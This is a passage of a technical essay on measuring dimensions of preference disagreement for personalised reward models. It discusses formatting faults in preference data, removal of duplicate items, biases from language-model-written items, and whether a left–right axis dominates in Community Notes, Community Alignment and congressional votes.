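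Testing on held-out choices didn't reveal the fault, because the held-out pairs had the same brackets. After Eldagla and colleagues gave both sides the same format, held-out accuracy fell from about 98 to 59 per cent, and the columns no longer collapsed into one. LoRe then did no better than the pretrained reward model it started from. The researchers also discarded 151 of 12,999 conversation turns because they had no rejected response. The original code had embedded the missing response as a pair of empty brackets.

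They corrected a second fault. LoRe can pull its basis towards the direction that a pretrained reward model uses to score responses. The code loaded that model without its scoring layer and used a column from an internal layer instead, so it pulled the basis towards a direction that was never meant to represent preference.

This account comes from Eldagla and colleagues, who were promoting a competing method. They say private correspondence with the LoRe team indicates that the preprocessing fault explains the gap between the published accuracies and their own. The explanation is plausible because the fault would produce both the near-perfect accuracy and the collapsed basis, and anyone can check the public code. The faults in that code don't count against the idea of a shared basis.

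The brackets created a false shared preference, which hid any differences between people. A formatting fault could also create a false difference. Suppose a dataset contains responses from several language models, and a storage error leaves stray symbols in one model's responses. People who like that model's style would appear to like the symbols, and a dimension for "stray symbols" would predict their choices well until someone fixed the error.

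Luo and colleagues used principal component analysis of the differences, which subtracts the average difference and so would not pick up a fault that affects every pair. If a share $p$ of all pairs has the offset $f$, it adds variance of $p(1-p)\lVert f \rVert^2$ along that direction. This variance is largest when half the pairs have the fault, which could then become the first component.

A useful check is to swap "chosen" and "rejected" at random in the raw data and rerun the whole procedure. Accuracy should fall to 50 per cent, because the labels are now random. LoRe's faulty code would still have scored about 98 per cent, since it would have put brackets around whichever response was labelled "rejected". The swap has to come before the formatting step. Swapping after the embeddings are made also randomises which side has the brackets, so accuracy falls to chance even when the fault is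 present.

Researchers can also test whether a superficial feature predicts the choices by itself. On 66,540 held-out pairs from Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues found that choosing the response with more words matched people's choices 50.8 per cent of the time, so length alone predicted those choices little better than chance.

A formatting dimension can reflect a real preference if annotators saw the formatting when they chose, but not if the formatting entered the data afterwards. Annotators in Community Alignment could see whether a response used prose or lists, and they disagreed more about this than about any other feature that Movva and colleagues measured. A dataset may still exaggerate the importance of a formatting difference by repeating it.

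### Removing duplicates and what it costs

The most direct remedy is to compute an embedding for every item, find pairs whose embeddings are nearly parallel, and delete one item from each pair. For preference data, the comparison should use the differences $\Delta$ instead of the prompts and treat $\Delta$ and $-\Delta$ as the same contrast, because swapping the two responses doesn't change what the item measures.

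The main drawback of using embeddings to find near-duplicate items is that they measure similarity of text, which isn't the same as similarity of answers. "The state should guarantee jobs" and "The state should not guarantee jobs" may have very similar embeddings, but a researcher may want both in order to catch people who agree with everything. The similarity threshold is also a judgement call. In the set of concepts that Eldagla and colleagues used to interpret reward directions, "safety" and "values" had a cosine similarity of 0.98, so they would be treated as duplicates at almost any threshold, although the two words mean different things.

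Before deleting anything, a researcher can measure how much repetition a set contains. Eldagla and colleagues used the effective rank. They take the singular values of the set, rescale them to add up to 1, compute the entropy and exponentiate it:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the $i$-th rescaled singular value. The effective rank is 10 for ten equally strong, unrelated directions and 1 for ten copies of the same direction. Their eleven concepts had an effective rank of only 3.48, and the five that concerned quality had an effective rank of 1.54. For their simulated users, they kept one concept to represent the quality group and added six about style. The resulting twelve concepts had an effective rank of 5.19, so they still overlapped considerably.

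Keeping one item per cluster, as they did with the quality concepts, stops a cluster from gaining weight through its size, but it makes the measurement less precise. If paraphrases correlate at 0.8, one of them measures the underlying opinion with a reliability of 0.8, while the average of twelve has a reliability of 0.98. Averaging each person's answers within a cluster and analysing the average as a single item keeps the precision and removes the repetition. This works only if people answered several items in each cluster, which is uncommon in preference data.

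A third approach keeps all the items and models the extra similarity between some of them. In the earlier example, two paraphrases have a correlation of 0.8, of which the broad value explains 0.3. The researcher can assign the remaining 0.5 to a covariance between the two noise terms, so that it no longer distorts the loadings. This takes one extra parameter per pair, and twelve paraphrases form 66 pairs. A bifactor model needs fewer parameters because it gives every item a loading on a general dimension and adds only one dimension for each cluster.

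A bifactor model can fit very different patterns of data, including implausible ones. Bonifay, Cai and colleagues describe this problem in research on the "p factor", a proposed general dimension of mental illness. Researchers there have mistaken repeated good fit for confirmation of the theory, even though the loadings have varied markedly between studies and some of the cluster dimensions have had low reliability. A researcher who uses a bifactor model to absorb duplicates should therefore specify the clusters from the items' content before looking at the answers.

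The last option is to give each item in a cluster of $k$ a weight of $1/k$, so that the cluster counts as one item. In the first example, this reduces the eigenvalue of the twelve paraphrases from 9.8 to 0.8, and the broad value comes first again. But applying the same rule to the twenty distinct items would reduce their eigenvalue from 6.7 to 0.3, and the paraphrases would again come first. The order of the dimensions therefore depends on which items the researcher has already decided to count as the same.

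*Maladaptive Variants of Adaptive Traits and Bloated Specific Factors* recommends balanced collections of scales, which would make many of these corrections unnecessary. Balancing a collection requires deciding beforehand what the items should cover. Splitting the items at random can't replace that decision, because copies of the same question usually land in both halves.

### When similar items are not duplicates

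A reasonable objection to all these remedies is that small differences in wording sometimes matter a great deal. "Abortion should be legal up to 12 weeks" and "Abortion should be legal up to 24 weeks" differ by one number, and many people would accept the first and reject the second. A filter based on text similarity might delete one of these items and lose the disagreement over the time limit.

The objection is right about text similarity, but people's answers can show whether two items are duplicates. The natural benchmark is the correlation between people's answers to the same item on two occasions. Suppose people answer each statement twice, a month apart, and their two sets of answers correlate at 0.8. If two similar statements also correlate at 0.8 with each other, they measure the same thing as far as anyone can tell. If they correlate at only 0.5, the correlation corrected for unreliability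 is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.63. They then share only about 40 per cent of their stable variance, so deleting one would lose information.

This test can also provide evidence that a narrow cluster is not bloated. Ferrando and Morales-Vives criticize a tradition, associated with Cattell's followers, of distrusting any scale whose items are highly consistent. They argue that a scale can be consistent because its subject is narrow, without any of its items being paraphrases. If the items were paraphrases, some pairs would remain correlated after the model had accounted for the common trait. But this evidence is limited, because their own account of inflated loadings implies that a few redundant pairs can leave almost no remaining correlation.

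Even a cluster without duplicates may not be worth treating as a separate dimension. *An Examination of a New Psychometric Method for Optimizing Multi-Faceted Assessment Instruments* argues that the usual ways of building questionnaires are poor at screening out unhelpful subdivisions, which inflates the number of traits researchers report. Evidence from outside the cluster can help researchers decide whether to treat it as separate.

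Evidence from outside the factor analysis supports the split between equality and merit. The old fairness questionnaire tracked Americans' views on inequality but missed their views on merit. Those views came from separate questions, so the number of merit items in the factor analysis can't explain the difference. This matters because Atari and colleagues wrote many items about merit, which could have created a merit factor in the same way that 15 scales created a separate factor for the self. The same kind of evidence could show whether problems with the sense of self are distinct from neuroticism, for example if a short scale for them predicted something about people's lives that equally reliable neuroticism scores did not.

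## Values brought in by language models that write the items

Atari and colleagues wrote their merit items to test a distinction they had set out in advance. Researchers who ask a language model to write items often have no such distinction in mind, so the contrasts in the dataset are whatever the model tends to produce. A model can also name the dimensions or make the choices in place of people. Its tendencies can affect a different part of the calculation in each of these roles.

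### Prompts, responses, labels and names

In the reward model, a user's choice between two responses depends on $\Delta^\top V w_u$, where the prompts and candidate responses determine the embedding differences $\Delta$. A language model that writes the prompts sets the mix of items and therefore the order of the dimensions. A language model that writes the responses determines which directions the differences span. If it always writes traditional answers in a warm tone and secular answers in a brisk one, people who only like the warmth will appear to hold traditional values.

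Labelling by a language model affects the user weights $w_u$. A single model with fixed instructions amounts to one user, so its labels contain no disagreement between people. Researchers can tell it to play many people, as Shenfeld and colleagues did, but the axes then depend on the traits in those instructions and how the model portrays them.

Labelling errors matter more when they follow a pattern. The GPT-4o judge that Zhang and colleagues used matched their hand labels on 78.3 per cent of comparisons for survival versus self-expression values. If its errors were random, its labels would correlate at about 0.57 (0.783 − 0.217) with the correct ones, which would weaken the signal without changing the direction of the axis. If the judge tended to mistake politeness for self-expression, the axis would partly measure politeness.

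When a language model names the value dimensions first and researchers build $V$ from those names, the fit uses only $V^\top\Delta$, the part of each difference that lies along the named directions, so it can't represent a preference for anything at right angles to all of them. If researchers instead compute $V$ from people's choices and then ask a model for names, a bad name misleads readers but doesn't change any predictions.

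### The same concept from two models

The cleanest measurement of a model's influence is for the directions that researchers use to name dimensions. To find a direction for "confidence", for example, Eldagla and colleagues had a model write pairs of responses meant to differ only in confidence, then subtracted the average embedding of the less confident responses from that of the more confident ones. They did this for six concepts with two models, using identical prompts, and compared the resulting directions by cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones.

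They also split each model's pairs in half and computed a direction from each half:

| Concept | Between the two models | Between halves, within each model |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | −0.248 | 0.850 and 0.945 |
| Confidence | 0.758 | 0.972 and 0.952 |
| Fluency | 0.775 | 0.971 and 0.942 |
| Diversity | 0.831 | 0.956 and 0.986 |
| Formatting | 0.930 | 0.990 and 0.981 |
| Creativity | 0.953 | 0.961 and 0.981 |
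| Mean | 0.667 | about 0.95 |

Sampling noise can't explain the gap. If the directions differed only because each model happened to write some examples and not others, two halves of the same model's examples would differ at least as much, since each half contains fewer examples. If the two models were expressing the same direction with independent noise, the cosine between them should be between 0.94 and 0.99 for all six concepts, based on the agreement between halves and the standard correction for test length. The observed cosine is fairly close to this range for creativity but well below it for confidence and fluency.

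Repetition pulls the mean down to 0.667; the other five concepts average 0.85. Yet Eldagla and colleagues inspected the repetition texts and found both sets correct. One possible explanation is that making text repetitive also changed other features, perhaps length or tone, and that these changes differed between the models. Suppose both directions contain the same repetition component, of length 1, and perpendicular side effects of length 1.29 that point in opposite directions. The cosine between the two directions is then (1 − 1.66) / (1 + 1.66), or −0.25, even though both models wrote more repetitive text when asked.

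This instability matters because the alignments researchers want to interpret can be very small. The direction shared by Community Alignment's annotators had cosines of only about 0.03 to 0.08 with the concepts it matched. Seven of eleven concepts matched it better than random directions did. When Eldagla and colleagues repeated the comparison with text from the second model, the order of the concepts stayed the same, but diversity no longer matched the shared direction better than random directions did. They recommend reporting which model wrote the text or averaging over several models.

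The test covered few models and only one set of prompts. According to the paper's appendices, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its concept texts, so the two models probably came from the same company. Models from different companies might disagree more. Rewording the prompt for a single model might also change the directions, so the choice of model may be only part of the problem.

More importantly, these are concept directions, not dimensions learned from people. A concept direction is the average $\Delta$ of the pairs behind it, so if researchers used such pairs as items, the two models would have given them items that point in different directions. But nobody chose between these responses, so the test can't show how far a dimension of human disagreement would move.

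### What "diverse values" leaves to the model

Zhang and colleagues ask the model for "diverse values" without naming any. This spares the researchers from deciding beforehand what people disagree about, but it leaves the model to select a few of the many values that could bear on a prompt.

In the first turn of each Community Alignment conversation, a model wrote three of the four responses together in this way, and the fourth was a default answer from Llama. The instruction improved coverage of the Inglehart–Welzel values, but it does not ensure that the chosen values are relevant to the request.

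Environmental sustainability is a likely example of a value introduced by the model that wrote the responses. Community Alignment's annotators tended to reject responses that stressed it, which Movva and colleagues attribute to irrelevance. The feature occurs in 13 per cent of the data. If users didn't ask about sustainability, the topic must have come from the model, plausibly because it was asked for diverse values. Adding eco-friendly options is an easy way to make one set of travel tips or gift ideas seem to reflect different values from another.

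That last step is an inference, because the model might mention sustainability just as often without the instruction. Researchers could check by generating ordinary answers to the same prompts and counting how many stress it.

Movva and colleagues worry that a reward model trained on these choices will learn to penalize sustainability even when a user asks about it. The same confusion between disliking digressions and disliking sustainability could distort a value dimension. Suppose one annotator cares about the environment but dislikes digressions, while another has no interest in the environment and doesn't mind digressions. The first will reject the sustainable options more often, so an axis named "sustainability" would place the two in the wrong order. Including prompts for which sustainability matters would help separate concern for the environment from tolerance of digressions.

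### A list of values from GPT-4

Some researchers use a model to write the list of values itself. For *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built the ValuePrism dataset from 31,000 situations that people had typed into Delphi, an online demonstration of a moral judgement system. GPT-4 listed the values, rights and duties relevant to each situation and marked whether each one supported or opposed the action. If someone lies to protect a friend's feelings, for instance, honesty counts against the lie and the friend's well-being counts in favour of it.

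The dataset has 218,000 entries, or about seven per situation. Of these, 97,700 are values, but only 4,200 different values appear, each about 23 times on average. People wrote the situations, but a single model generated the terms describing what was at stake in them.

Sorensen and colleagues had crowdworkers check a tenth of the data rather than assume that GPT-4's lists were correct or representative. All three annotators approved 91 per cent of the entries and 87 per cent of the marks for support or opposition. When asked to add anything missing, the workers made suggestions only 0.35 per cent of the time.

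The approval rates are good evidence that the entries are relevant. The low rate of suggestions is much weaker evidence that the lists are complete, because thinking of a missing value is harder than recognizing one. In another experiment that supports this reading, Sorensen and colleagues trained smaller models on ValuePrism and compared their lists with GPT-4's on 200 new situations. People favoured the models that listed more than 11 considerations, for both coverage and accuracy. The shorter lists were evidently incomplete, even if few people could have named the missing considerations.

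To see whose values the dataset represents, the researchers recruited 613 people, trying to include marginalized groups, and collected 31,000 judgements on 683 entries. They found no significant differences between demographic groups. Each entry received about 45 judgements, spread over many groups, so a difference on any particular entry would have been hard to detect.

Researchers would learn little about value dimensions even if everyone agreed with the lists, because two people can agree that honesty and friendship both bear on the lie and still disagree about whether to tell it. ValuePrism is therefore best seen as a source of contrasts that researchers could build into items. They would still have to collect people's choices on those items to find out which contrasts divide them.

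### Generating the dimensions themselves

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) has a model write the dimensions too. For each of 100 pairs of options, such as two films, Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, is asked to imagine a large, diverse group of people choosing between them and writes five reasons for each side. The model merges the resulting 1,000 reasons into about 50 themes, then condenses those into 10 or 15 dimensions. Each dimension has a name, a description of both ends and a sketch of a typical person at each end.

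The same model then judges which of two options has more of each quality. A Bradley–Terry model converts these judgments into a score for every option, and a regression finds, for each quality, the direction in embedding space that best predicts the scores. These directions form the basis $V$. The researchers use data from people only after this, to estimate each person's weights.

The prompt for merging the reasons calls them "reasons that people gave", although Qwen wrote all of them. Because one model supplies the reasons, the themes and the scores, agreement between these stages is not independent evidence that the dimensions are right. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the dimensions may reflect the model's biases, and they did not compare the dimensions with an outside list of values.

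The wording of the prompts also restricts which kinds of dimension can appear. The condensing prompt limits dimensions to single qualities that run from absent to strong, and rules out contrasts such as humour against horror. The researchers also wrote a prompt that generates dimensions directly from a description of the domain, but they did not use it in their studies with people. That prompt requires real trade-offs in which both ends have supporters, and excludes dimensions on which one end is simply better.

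Under the second prompt, humour versus horror would be a natural candidate for a dimension. "Moral Integrity", which the studies did use, would probably not qualify, because few people would defend its low end, which describes actions that may compromise a person's ethics for convenience or gain. Such a dimension may help to predict choices, but mainly as part of the average taste that everyone shares.

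In two experiments, one on moral dilemmas and one on films, each participant made 20 choices. About 150 participants per experiment saw no information about the dimensions. For them, the named basis predicted held-out choices better than a random basis of the same size, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. A random basis is a weak comparison, because ten random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions cover about 0.24 per cent of the variance on average, while the ten named directions for dilemmas cover 15 per cent.

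Comparing the named basis with principal components of the options' embeddings is a harder test, because the components also capture a lot of variance but involve no named values. The named basis did better on dilemmas and about equally well on films. A language model's descriptions can evidently pick out useful parts of an embedding space, but these results don't establish that the list of values is complete or that people disagree along the named axes.

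People's approval of a description isn't enough to validate it either, because a description can feel accurate without helping to predict what someone will choose. In the film experiment, some participants could affirm or remove the model's statements about their tastes. They clearly preferred the resulting summaries, but their edits did not improve predictions (a change of −0.7 points, not significant).

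Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied the method to 50 chatbot responses but did not test the result on people. The 15 dimensions it produced explained only 6 per cent of the variance, about a seventh of what 15 principal components would explain, and they overlapped considerably. One was "Sustainability", whose typical person values "eco-consciousness and social responsibility".

A script name in the paper's code suggests that these responses came from Community Alignment. If so, a model had probably inserted a topic that annotators tended to reject, and that topic became a named human preference in a basis that used none of the annotators' choices.

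### Using model-written items with safeguards

Despite these problems, model-written items are cheap to produce in very large numbers and give researchers unusual control. For their simulated users, Eldagla and colleagues had a model write 20 responses to each of 60 prompts, one response for each end of ten concepts, so that every user could judge the same set. Few human writers could do this consistently. Models can also supply contrasting responses that ordinary sampling rarely produces, such as the traditional answers missing from most candidate sets.

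A single language model can repeat the same habit across hundreds of thousands of items. Human authors also have blind spots, as the old fairness questionnaire showed, but several authors are likely to have different habits. Datasets written by the same model may share its omissions, so finding the same dimensions in all of them would be weaker evidence than it appears.

Using several generators helps with habits peculiar to one model. Averaging the two fluency directions, for example, gives a direction with a cosine of 0.94 to each. For repetition, the average has a cosine of only 0.61 to each, so it would be better to report the disagreement than to average the two directions. Using several generators helps less with a bias they share. Zhang and colleagues sampled from 21 models and still found few traditional answers in English.

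Researchers can also include items that people wrote. Community Alignment includes annotators' own prompts, which reduces the model's control over topics, but models wrote the responses. Having people write some responses would be a stronger check. If an axis separates annotators on model-written responses but not on human-written responses with the same contrast, it probably reflects something about the model's style.

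The third safeguard is to ask people for their reasons before a model has proposed any. Explanations collected after a choice, like those in Community Alignment, are useful but mostly concern the responses that people saw. People could instead describe what they would want from an answer, and a model could then add to their list. Wojtowicz and colleagues already compare the embeddings of the reasons with those of the finished dimensions to check that the dimensions cover the reasons. Because Qwen wrote those reasons, this check can only detect what the model lost while condensing its list. Using people's reasons could also reveal values that the model never listed.

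## Whether a left–right axis dominates the dimensions found

A single left–right dimension usually accounts for most of the variation in legislators' votes. Andreou and Sirivianos (*Two Fault Lines*, 2026) note in their review of earlier work that studies of social media also tend to report one dominant partisan score. People who judge chatbot answers might divide in the same way, whatever items they are given.

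The expectation that a left–right axis will dominate combines three claims: that this axis accounts for the most variance, that the leading axis correlates with party or ideology, and that no other axis is stable. Each can be true without the others. For example, people's taste for sustainability might correlate with their politics, while disagreement about bullet points accounts for more variance and has nothing to do with politics. A left–right axis can also account for the most variance because most of the items are political, and smaller axes may still be equally stable.

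### One factor by design

The largest body of evidence comes from Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Each note is therefore an item. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, give the core of the model that predicts rater $u$'s rating of note $n$:

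$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is a constant, $i_u$ is the rater's general leniency, and $i_n$ is how helpful people find the note regardless of their viewpoint. The last term is the one-dimensional factor model, where $f_u$ is the user weight and $f_n$ is the note's loading. The system learns all these numbers from the ratings alone, without any information about politics.

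In the version that Alimohammadi and colleagues describe, X shows a note to the public if $i_n$ is at least 0.4, which requires support from people who usually disagree. Suppose there are two camps of raters, at +1 and −1 on the factor, and $\mu + i_u$ is 0.3 for everyone. One note averages 0.75 in both camps, which gives $i_n = 0.45$ and $f_n = 0$, so X shows it. Another averages 0.9 in the first camp and 0.1 in the second, which gives $i_n = 0.2$ and $f_n = 0.4$, so X doesn't show it. If nine tenths of the second note's ratings come from the first camp, its overall average is 0.82, which is higher than the first note's.

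This example ignores the penalty that X applies to large values when fitting the model. The penalty is five times heavier on $\mu$, $i_u$ and $i_n$ than on the factors, so the model attributes as much as possible to differences in viewpoint. X's researchers chose this to reduce the risk of showing poor notes, but the factor's apparent strength therefore depends partly on how the penalty is set.

X says in its documentation that it uses one factor in the model "to avoid overfitting" and expects to add more as the data grow. With few ratings per person, a second factor could fit chance patterns instead of real disagreements. According to Andreou and Sirivianos, X has since added separate models for particular topics and groups of users, but each still has a single factor. A rater can therefore have different positions in a topic-specific model and the main model, but neither model can represent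 two kinds of disagreement about the same note.

A one-factor model returns one axis however many ways people disagree. Community Notes has a single axis because its designers chose such a model, so the single axis is not evidence that people divide along only one line. What the axis measures has to be determined from data.

### The main divide in thirteen countries

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, studied this question with 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings. X doesn't reveal which accounts belong to its raters, so they refitted the model and compared each note's factor with the politics of the account whose post the note was about.

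They placed accounts politically by which members of parliament each one followed. The strongest pattern in these follows gave them the main political divide in each country. They also used an expert survey of political parties to place the accounts on a left–right scale and an anti-elite scale, which measures criticism of elites and institutions.

In the United States, the factor closely matches party. About 95 per cent of notes under posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side, and about the same share under Democrats' posts fell on the other. The positions of people who cited news outlets in notes also correlated at 0.74 with ratings of those outlets' political slant by the company Ad Fontes Media.

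Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then tested how well an account's political position predicted which side of the factor most of its notes fell on. They measured this by the AUC, the probability that a random account from one side scores higher than a random account from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across the 13 countries, the main political divide had an average AUC of about 0.81, but the left–right scale sometimes did much worse:

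| | Main political divide | Left–right scale | Anti-elite scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| France | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Argentina | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Israel | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Brazil | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

In Argentina, attitudes to elites predicted the factor far better than left–right position did. In Brazil, even the two scales together reached only 0.77, so the main divide there seems to include something that neither scale measures. The American figures are probably identical because of the two-party system. Two parties always lie on one line, so calibrating the scales on party positions can't separate left–right position from attitudes to elites.

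The left–right scale, which mainly concerns economics, relates to other attitudes differently across countries. Among the three Polish parties in the expert survey, those further left on the scale tended to be more culturally conservative. Law and Justice, for example, counts as a right-wing party but supports several left-leaning economic policies. Poles who called themselves left-wing in their profiles therefore tended to land on the right of the scale. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite research that finds a similar pattern in most post-communist countries of eastern Europe, where the main divide runs from left-authoritarian to right-libertarian, rather than from left-libertarian to right-authoritarian as in western Europe.

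Pooling annotators from several countries can hide a dominant dimension. Suppose economic and cultural attitudes correlate at +0.5 in one country and −0.5 in another, and the two samples are otherwise alike. The correlation in the pooled data is zero, so the analysis finds two equally strong dimensions, although one dimension is stronger than the other within each country.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's results are good evidence that the factor is political, but the results for the 13 countries aren't independent of each other. X fits its main model to ratings from all countries together, and many people rate notes from more than one country. About 60 per cent of those who rated a Japanese note had also rated an American one. These shared raters put the countries' positions on a common axis, which helps explain why the left is on the same side of the factor in all 13.

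The items also make a political axis more likely to emerge. Political content made up 65 per cent of the annotated posts and attracted 77 per cent of the ratings. The comparison covered only accounts that followed at least three members of parliament, so it excluded people with little interest in politics. Because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti fitted a single factor, as X does, they could not test whether the ratings contain other stable axes.

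### A second axis in the same ratings

Andreou and Sirivianos tested this by refitting the model with more factors. Their main analysis used 213 million ratings of 2.3 million notes. They compared models with different numbers of factors on a smaller, later release of 56 million ratings, setting aside 2 per cent of the ratings to measure prediction error:

| Number of factors | Typical error (root mean square) | Share of original squared error that the last factor removes |
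|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.377 | – |
| 1 | 0.309 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.290 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.289 | 0.3% |

A single axis dominates. Measured by squared error, the first factor improves prediction about four times as much as the second. The second still makes a clear contribution, but the third adds almost nothing.

Held-out prediction is a better test than share of variance, the usual measure, which gives a different impression. A fitted factor can absorb variance from noise. When Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled the ratings at random, two factors still split the variance equally, even though they predicted nothing. In the main analysis, the first axis accounted for 57 per cent of the variance in the notes' factors and the second for 43 per cent. In the model with three factors, the shares were 36, 33 and 31 per cent, which would suggest three axes of similar importance.

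Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first axis as left against right because notes on immigration, elections and climate divide raters strongly along it, while notes on scams and cryptocurrency divide them much less. They interpret the second as trust in institutions because notes on COVID and Ukraine have the most extreme average positions on it. They acknowledge that this second label is tentative, since they had no direct measure of anyone's trust in institutions. Part of the second axis may also reflect region or language. The user groups that X assigns on those grounds explain 7 per cent of the variance among active raters on the second axis and 4 per cent on the first.

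The second axis captures a difference between raters that carries over between topics. Andreou and Sirivianos estimated raters' positions from eight topics and used them to predict ratings on two others, COVID and Ukraine. The first axis reduced the typical error by 0.049 for COVID and 0.031 for Ukraine, and the second reduced it by a further 0.064 and 0.070. When they shuffled raters' positions on the second axis, its contribution disappeared.

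This is strong evidence that left–right is not the only stable dimension, but weaker evidence about which axis matters more, because Andreou and Sirivianos chose these topics for loading heavily on the second axis. The second axis in this test also correlated about equally with both axes of the main analysis, so it may not be the axis they call institutional trust.

The topic of the notes also affects which direction looks most important. For each topic, Andreou and Sirivianos found the direction in which its notes spread out most. For immigration, elections and guns, this direction was only 2 degrees from the left–right axis, but it was 43 degrees away for Ukraine and 49 degrees away for Israel and Gaza. An analyst who had only the notes about Israel and Gaza would therefore probably find a leading axis well away from the left–right axis, and might give it a different name.

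They report that the first axis is very stable, moving by only about 0.14 degrees when they redrew the notes at random 400 times. But each redrawn set had roughly the same mix of topics as the original, so the result shows that there are enough notes to locate the axis for this mix, but not whether another mix would produce the same axis.

Treating disagreement as one-dimensional may have practical drawbacks. Among notes that barely divided raters on the first axis and had at least 100 ratings, X published 72 per cent of those that were least divisive on the second axis, but only 12 per cent of those that were most divisive on it. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. Andreou and Sirivianos also found that these notes had a low $i_n$ in the two-factor model, so adding a factor without changing the publication rule would not have led to their publication. It would, however,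 have shown that raters at one end of the second axis found them helpful.

The strength of the political axis can also change over a few months, even among the same people. In September 2022, X began basing people's permission to write notes on how well their ratings matched the system's eventual verdicts. Alimohammadi and colleagues followed 1,202 users who were active before and after the change. The correlation between their ratings and the alignment term $f_u f_n$ fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The researchers suspect that people with minority views had started to rate strategically. But the mix of items also changed, because controversial posts attracted relatively fewer notes after the new rule, so the fall may have more than one cause.

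### Annotators who disagree about lists

The results for Community Alignment were very different. Its annotators differed most over prose versus lists, for which Movva and colleagues estimated a standard deviation, $\tau$, of 0.42. The next three features all had a $\tau$ of 0.22: writing drafts as plain prose without an outline or template, giving practical suggestions instead of ethical or philosophical critiques, and emphasizing sustainability. Cultural or spiritual reflections came fifth, at 0.21.

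Politics did matter for some of these preferences. Five features varied significantly with annotators' politics:

- cultural or spiritual reflections
- environmental sustainability
- community and social relationships
- technology-based solutions
- food and cooking

Annotators' preference for prose or lists varied with age, education and gender, but it wasn't among the features that varied significantly with politics. Politics can therefore help predict some of the annotators' preferences without explaining their largest disagreement.

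This ranking treats each feature separately, but a left–right dimension could combine several of them. Movva and colleagues standardized the features, so if the features vary independently between response pairs, adding the squares of their $\tau$ values gives a rough upper limit for such a dimension. Sustainability and spiritual reflections together contribute 0.09. Food contributes only 0.005, because its $\tau$ of 0.07 is among the lowest. The two remaining features are outside the top five, so each contributes at most 0.21², or 0.04. The total is at most about 0.19, compared with 0.42² = 0.18 for prose or lists alone.

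A political axis could therefore match the disagreement over prose and lists only if politics explained almost every difference between annotators on all five features. That is very unlikely, because people with the same politics differ in how much they like spiritual reflections or eco-friendly travel tips.

The choice of items may also explain this result. The model that wrote Community Alignment's ready-made prompts was instructed to avoid politics, so the dataset may understate political disagreement, while Community Notes may exaggerate it. But answers to almost any prompt can differ in formatting.

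Accounting for even the largest disagreement, over prose or lists, improves prediction only slightly. A personal weight on this preference, estimated from up to 16 of a person's conversations, raised the AUC on that person's remaining choices by at most 1.1 per cent. Movva and colleagues chose not to personalise political features, because a chatbot that adapts to its user's politics could create an echo chamber, so there is no comparable figure for politics.

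### How pooling votes makes one dimension dominate

Legislatures are often cited as a case where one dimension is enough to describe disagreement, but that finding depends partly on which votes researchers analyse together. *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered* grouped votes in the United States Congress from 1955 to 2008 by bill and by policy area, then measured how much each added dimension reduced errors in classifying legislators' votes. Votes on individual bills usually showed complex patterns. In larger groupings, voting appeared to have fewer dimensions, and the liberal–conservative dimension appeared more dominant.

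The signal formula shows how this can happen without any change in legislators' views. Suppose each bill has ten votes. Five divide legislators by party and five by an unrelated conflict specific to that bill, such as which regions would receive the money. If each vote has a loading of 0.5 on its dimension and positions have a variance of 1, party and the bill-specific conflict each have a signal of 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, so an analyst who studies one bill finds two equal dimensions.

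Now suppose the analyst pools 50 such bills, each with its own conflict. Party has a signal of 62.5, while every other conflict still has 1.25, so the party dimension looks 50 times as important as any other. But half of the votes have nothing to do with party, and the other conflicts together have the same signal as party. Each looks unimportant because it affects only a few votes.

A conflict that recurs on 50 bills is broader than one that appears on a single bill, so the larger analysis isn't wrong, but it can't show that party explains most of what happens on a typical bill. The smaller analyses can produce extra dimensions that just reflect chance patterns, because each model is fitted to only a few votes.

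The same effect could appear in preference data that cover many subjects. In a pooled analysis, disagreements specific to cooking, parenting or programming might each be too small to notice, while a contrast that recurs across all of them, such as political tone or formatting, might be the first dimension found.

Legislators also face pressure from party leaders over how to vote, which annotators don't, so voting records are a poor guide to how many dimensions annotators' preferences should have. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2014 paper by Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks, who found that when parties are strongly polarised, one dimension can fit the votes well even if legislators differ on several underlying issues. Party leaders also influence which questions come to a vote, as they did in the Senate that Jackman studied.

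### Broad influence or too many political items

A dominant left–right axis has two plausible explanations. Politics may organise many of people's opinions, so that someone's view on immigration helps predict what they think about vaccines, cars or raising children. Or the dataset may contain many contested political items. The size of the axis can't distinguish between these explanations when most items are political, because the axis would be large under either one.

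They make different predictions about everyday items. Suppose people's political positions have a variance of 1 and political items have loadings of 0.5 on the left–right axis. If politics also influences everyday choices, everyday items might have loadings of 0.4. If it doesn't, their loadings are zero. For a set of 100 items, the signals are:

| | 77 political items | 10 political items |
|---|---|---|
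| Politics influences everyday choices | 22.9 | 16.9 |
| Politics influences only political items | 19.3 | 2.5 |

With 77 political items, roughly the share of political ratings on Community Notes, the results look much alike whether or not politics influences everyday choices. With ten, the signal is almost seven times as large if it does as if it doesn't. Testing whether people's political positions predict their choices on nonpolitical items would therefore settle which case holds.

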